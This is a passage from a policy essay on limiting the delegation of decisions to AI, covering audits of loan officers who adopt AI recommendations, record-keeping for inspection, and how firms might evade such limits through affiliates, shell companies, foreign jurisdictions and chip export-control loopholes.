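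Repeating a sample of decisions costs much less. Each year, a second officer would decide 200 of the refused applications afresh, without seeing the AI system's recommendation or the first officer's answer, at $10 each, or $2,000 in total. Careful officers also disagree with one another, so the regulator needs to know how often two unaided officers disagree. If they disagree on 10 percent of files, but the second officer would have approved 25 percent of these refusals, the first officers are probably adopting the system's mistakes. Sampling finds a mistake only after the applicant has lost the loan, and it doesn't help applicants outside the sample unless the lender reopens similar cases.

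A regulator could also plant fictional applications that the AI system wrongly recommends refusing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar test for AI companies, measuring the share of deliberately flawed proposals that staff override. Airports already test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans. If a loan officer normally catches 80 percent of planted errors, the chance that she would catch fewer than 10 out of 20 is below one in 1,000, so a score that low is unlikely to be bad luck. The regulator should choose the cases, because a lender that chose them could warn its staff.

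### Inspecting work that leaves no workplace

Regulators may find AI use even harder to inspect than home work. An inspector who got into a house could see a child at a loom, but a loan officer copying a chatbot's answer looks much like one thinking about the application. An employee can use a chatbot on a phone, and a firm can run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no AI company keeps a record.

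However, software can record details that nobody knew about home workers. Officials had to visit embroiderers to find out how long a piece took, whereas a lender's system can log when an officer opened a file, which documents she viewed and how often she overruled the recommendation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks companies for evidence of oversight such as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, because an organizational chart does not prove oversight.

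Such records are much more useful for detecting reviewers who approve without reading than for detecting employees who secretly use a chatbot. A conversation on an employee's personal account leaves no trace in the lender's system. The AI Act requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control, generally for at least six months, and an applicant may complain after that period. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office enter premises, question staff and order companies to preserve data, but only for certain systems, so national authorities would have to inspect most lenders.

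The lender also controls its own logs and may have set them up to record as little as possible. Inspectors therefore need evidence from other sources, as they do when a factory understates its workforce. They could compare the logs with the AI provider's bills and the screening firm's files, and ask employees how many refusals they had to approve each day.

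## Limits on AI delegation: affiliates, shell companies and lax jurisdictions

A lender that doesn't want its staff to decide loan refusals could also make the loans through another company, or from another country. Whether this avoids the limit depends on what the limit attaches to. A legislature could attach it to the developer of the AI system, the hardware that runs it, the place where someone uses the output, or the person the decision affects.

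| The limit attaches to | Escape by changing the legal owner | Escape by changing the country |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Put the model in a separate company that is too small for the law to cover | Develop the model where no limit applies |
| The hardware | Have an unrestricted company buy the chips | Rent computing from a data center abroad |
| The place of use | Have an outside firm use the AI and pass on a finished decision | Have a firm abroad do the same |
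| The affected person | Lend through a shell company with no assets to pay a fine | Lend from a country that won't help collect the fine |

A limit that protects a country's residents is legally the hardest to escape, because borrowers don't move abroad to suit a lender. But the fines can still be difficult to collect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for collecting photos of people's faces. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France had already fined it €20 million each. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the law didn't apply to it. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable.

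A foreign lender would have more to lose than Clearview, because it may need local courts to recover unpaid loans. A legislature could bar those courts from helping the lender collect until it complied.

### How the chip controls spread

Export controls on AI chips are the closest observed case, though they restrict access to hardware, not delegation. A Chinese company that can get the computing power may delegate as many decisions to AI as it likes. The comparison is useful because the United States has had to extend the controls to cover changes of owner and location.

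The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to supply any company, anywhere in the world, whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. This requirement became unclear in May 2025, when the government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing chips worldwide. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies then obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

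On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs the controls, confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to these subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But the guidance let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they already had. The guidance did not define "bona fide", according to Holland & Knight (2026).

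A Chinese company could also rent computing from a data center abroad without buying any chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, restricts this. It works as follows for Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries:

1. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, in any country, that will give these companies access to a significant amount of computing.
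2. If a data center begins to supply that much later, its owner or operator needs a license.
3. A data center that already did so before the rule has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.
4. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, is exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

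The law firm also said that some of the Bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable. The rentals were hidden violations if they already needed a license, and leakage if they didn't. Some would have happened anyway, because a Chinese company with customers in Southeast Asia has good reason to rent computing near them.

### Splitting the computing

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. Data centers are linked if a network lets them share work and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has two sites and gives Chinese customers access to 500 H100s at each. Each site supplies 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a license.

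The operator could respond by separating the sites. Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Britain's 1867 threshold of fifty workers had a similar gap.

Chips training a large model have to exchange data constantly, so two unconnected groups of 500 are much less useful for training than one group of 1,000. But the two groups can run a finished model for separate users about as well as the single group could. The linking test is therefore better suited to restricting training than to restricting use.

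A limit on delegation would have to restrict how AI is used, and that use may need very little hardware. If an AI system processes 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to decide one loan application, and a single chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, that chip could decide the lender's 10,000 refusals in about 56 hours. A hardware threshold low enough to catch it would also cover very many ordinary businesses.

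### Front companies

Some people have used front companies to hide illegal exports. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The four allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never been involved in a real estate deal. Prosecutors said 400 chips reached China before investigators disrupted two more shipments.

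The next month, prosecutors announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The company and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and concealed their destination. These cases were violations, not leakage, and they can't show how many front companies went undetected.

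The November 2026 rule partly avoids the need to identify the real buyer, because it requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. A shell company in Singapore can't avoid the requirement just by hiding a Chinese owner. But the rule exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US-headquartered ultimate parent if the seller reports the transaction, which gives dishonest buyers a reason to falsely claim a US parent.

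### When two companies count as one

The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people that exporters generally need a license to supply. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a different name, and the subsidiary would not be on the list. In September 2025 the government introduced the Affiliates Rule to cover such subsidiaries. The rule automatically restricted any company in which listed companies held a combined stake of at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

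The rule was in effect for only about six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. During the suspension, the Entity List does not automatically cover a listed company's unlisted subsidiary, though the separate license requirement for advanced chips still applies if the ultimate parent is Chinese.

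A legislature could ask who controls a company instead of who owns half of it. The two tests can give different answers:

| Ownership of the buyer | 50 percent test | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company A owns 60% | Covered | Covered |
| A owns 30% and listed company B owns 20% | Covered | Depends on whether they control it together |
| A owns 49% and appoints most of the directors | Not covered | Covered |

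An exporter can apply the 50 percent test using a list of shareholders, but the owner can escape it by selling a few shares. A control test is harder to escape but also harder to apply, because the exporter may need to read contracts it has never seen. A law could combine the two tests by presuming control at 50 percent and letting the regulator prove control below that.

### A revenue threshold with and without affiliates

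California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Its threshold would suit a law limiting AI delegation, although the Act itself sets no such limits. The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controller. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended in 2026 to use a similar revenue test.

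Suppose a group consists of three companies, and the model company has trained a model above the computing threshold.

| Company | Revenue last year |
|---|---|
| Parent, which owns the other two | $20 million |
| Sales company, which sells access to the model | $570 million |
| Model company, which trains the model | $60 million |
| Whole group | $650 million |

The law includes affiliates' revenue, so it counts $650 million and the heavier duties apply. If it counted only the developer's own revenue, the group could avoid those duties with a contract that pays the model company a small fee, far below $500 million, and leaves the rest of the revenue with the sales company.

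The parent could still sell the sales company to an outside buyer. If the sale was real, the group would be left with $80 million in revenue and the heavier duties would no longer apply. But if the parent kept the right to choose the buyer's directors, it would probably still control the sales company. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a developer's importance, because a new company with billions of dollars from investors may have sold nothing yet.

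The same method would also get around a limit based on the number of decisions. If the loan rule covered only lenders with more than 2,500 refusals a year, a lender with 10,000 could split its business among five companies with 2,000 each. Counting the group's refusals together would prevent this.

### The AI Act's reach outside the EU

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and companies in the EU that use them. It also covers AI developers and users abroad if the output "is used in the Union". A screening firm in Singapore that uses AI to score applicants for a bank in Paris therefore can't escape the Act by keeping its servers and staff in Singapore. In this respect, the Act is much harder to avoid than the EU's ship recycling rule.

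The Act is less clear about output that reaches the EU by accident. Suppose a consultant in Brazil uses AI to write a report for a local client, who forwards it to a colleague in Madrid. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope Part 2* (2024) points out that the article covers output used in the EU, while an introductory recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. The consultant might be covered under the article's wording but not the recital's. A drafter would do better to use one test throughout. An intention test is fairer to the consultant, but it lets a company deny that it meant its output to reach the EU.

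Yew and colleagues describe a more deliberate way around the rule. A company could send an AI system's output to an employee outside the EU, who would use it to make a decision and send only that decision to Europe. The company could then argue that people in the EU used a human decision, not an AI system's output. Ordinary software could also take the employee's place. For example, several AI systems abroad might label a video's sounds and images, and a simple program might combine their labels into one tag for European users.

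These arguments might fail, because the recital states that the rule is meant to prevent circumvention. The EU Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores concerned a different law, but it suggests a useful test. A court could ask whether the person abroad drew strongly on the AI system's output, regardless of who sent the final message.

In at least one American case, having servers elsewhere was not enough to get the lawsuit dismissed. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data didn't apply because the conduct took place on remote servers. According to Yew and colleagues, the court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photos and uploaded them from Illinois.

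Companies may also be able to choose among regulators inside the EU. The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warned that differences between national sandboxes could lead developers to shop for the most favorable one. They may gain little by doing so, because a sandbox can't relax the law or guarantee that regulators will presume the system compliant afterward.

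### Would strict rules drive AI development abroad?

AI companies have repeatedly warned that regulation would drive AI development to other countries. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes later warnings from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" would move development to countries with little oversight, and that talent and investment would follow. The concern is reasonable for training, because a developer can train a model in a country with cheap power and convenient rules, then sell access to it elsewhere.

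Abiri thinks the threat is overstated. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap much more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets than to digital regulation. He adds that China, which companies often present as the unregulated competitor, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The Chinese company Baidu had to delay its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

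Abiri's positive evidence is less direct. British financial companies that joined a regulatory sandbox raised 15 percent more funding, but a sandbox gives selected companies help from the regulator, so it is a poor test of a strict limit. California's rules on zero-emission vehicles helped produce Tesla, but AI developers may not respond to regulation as carmakers did. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be very costly. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share.

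The companies' evidence has problems too. OpenAI did not leave the EU, and Altman said within days of his warning that it had no plans to. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 percent of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but many who consider moving never do. Britain also had no general AI law, so such a law can't explain their answers, although fear of a future one might have influenced them.

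Whether a company gains by moving depends on whether the rule applies to where the company is based or where its customers are. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act adds up to 17 percent to the cost of developing an affected system. Suppose a company in Paris spends €2 million developing a hiring tool, compliance adds €340,000, and the tool earns €1 million in the EU before that added cost. If the company moves to Dubai but keeps its European customers, it still has to comply. If it gives them up, it saves €340,000 but loses €1 million. If European customers brought in only €200,000, the company would do better to stop serving them, wherever it was based.

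A rule on AI use therefore gives developers little reason to relocate, though it may leave Europeans with fewer products. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, but California's vehicle rules still applied to the cars it sold in California.

The warning is more persuasive when a limit covers decisions inside a business that exports its products. If a law required that people, not AI, choose a car manufacturer's suppliers, a foreign competitor could let AI choose its own, cut its costs and sell its cars in the same market. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure. A rule on AI output might not cover the foreign car at all, because the buyer receives a car and not the AI system's recommendation.

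### What carries over from shipping and trade

A rule on output is the most promising remedy for decisions about identifiable people, such as loans, job applications and insurance claims. The foreign firm has to send a result to someone in the country, and the applicant or the local company can complain. For the exported car, a legislature would need a rule closer to the ban on goods made with forced labor. That rule would be harder to enforce than the ban on Xinjiang cotton, because investigators can trace cotton, while an AI system's choice of supplier leaves no trace in the car. The importing country could demand records, but the manufacturer would have written them itself.

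Inspection at the point of access resembles port inspection. Large data centers are expensive, use a great deal of electricity and can't easily move, so a regulator can find them. A rule that took effect in January 2026 also set conditions on access, allowing case-by-case approval of exports to China of chips such as the Nvidia H200 subject to requirements that included customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

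However, a ship has to keep entering ports, while a company that has downloaded a model can run it on its own computers indefinitely. Abiri notes that after Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the leak led other developers to produce many versions of it. A data center operator also usually knows who rents its computing and how much they use, so its records can help enforce a cap on computing. But those records show little about who made a decision, such as whether a loan officer read the file before refusing an applicant.

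Ownership disclosure would help the operator identify its customers. The November 2026 rule requires data centers and chip exporters to check whether customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China or the other restricted places. They have some reason to check properly, because "knowledge" under US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. But they also profit from the sale, and a customer can rent through a reseller whose ownership raises no concern. A regulator could require resellers to name the final user, much as Britain required some givers-out to list their outworkers. It would also need to verify the names, since a shell company can supply a false one.

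Chip export controls depend less on international agreement than a limit on AI delegation would. US export law reaches many chips made abroad with American technology, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Bureau has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. No government has similar power over AI systems that anyone can download.

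The main jurisdictions would therefore have to agree on a delegation limit, which they don't now. At a summit in Paris in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule also shows that a government may give up a restriction to get something else it wants, in that case rare earths. But an agreement wouldn't need to include every country. If the EU, the United States and China each applied the same limit to decisions about their own residents, a lender based elsewhere could avoid it only by giving up customers in all three.
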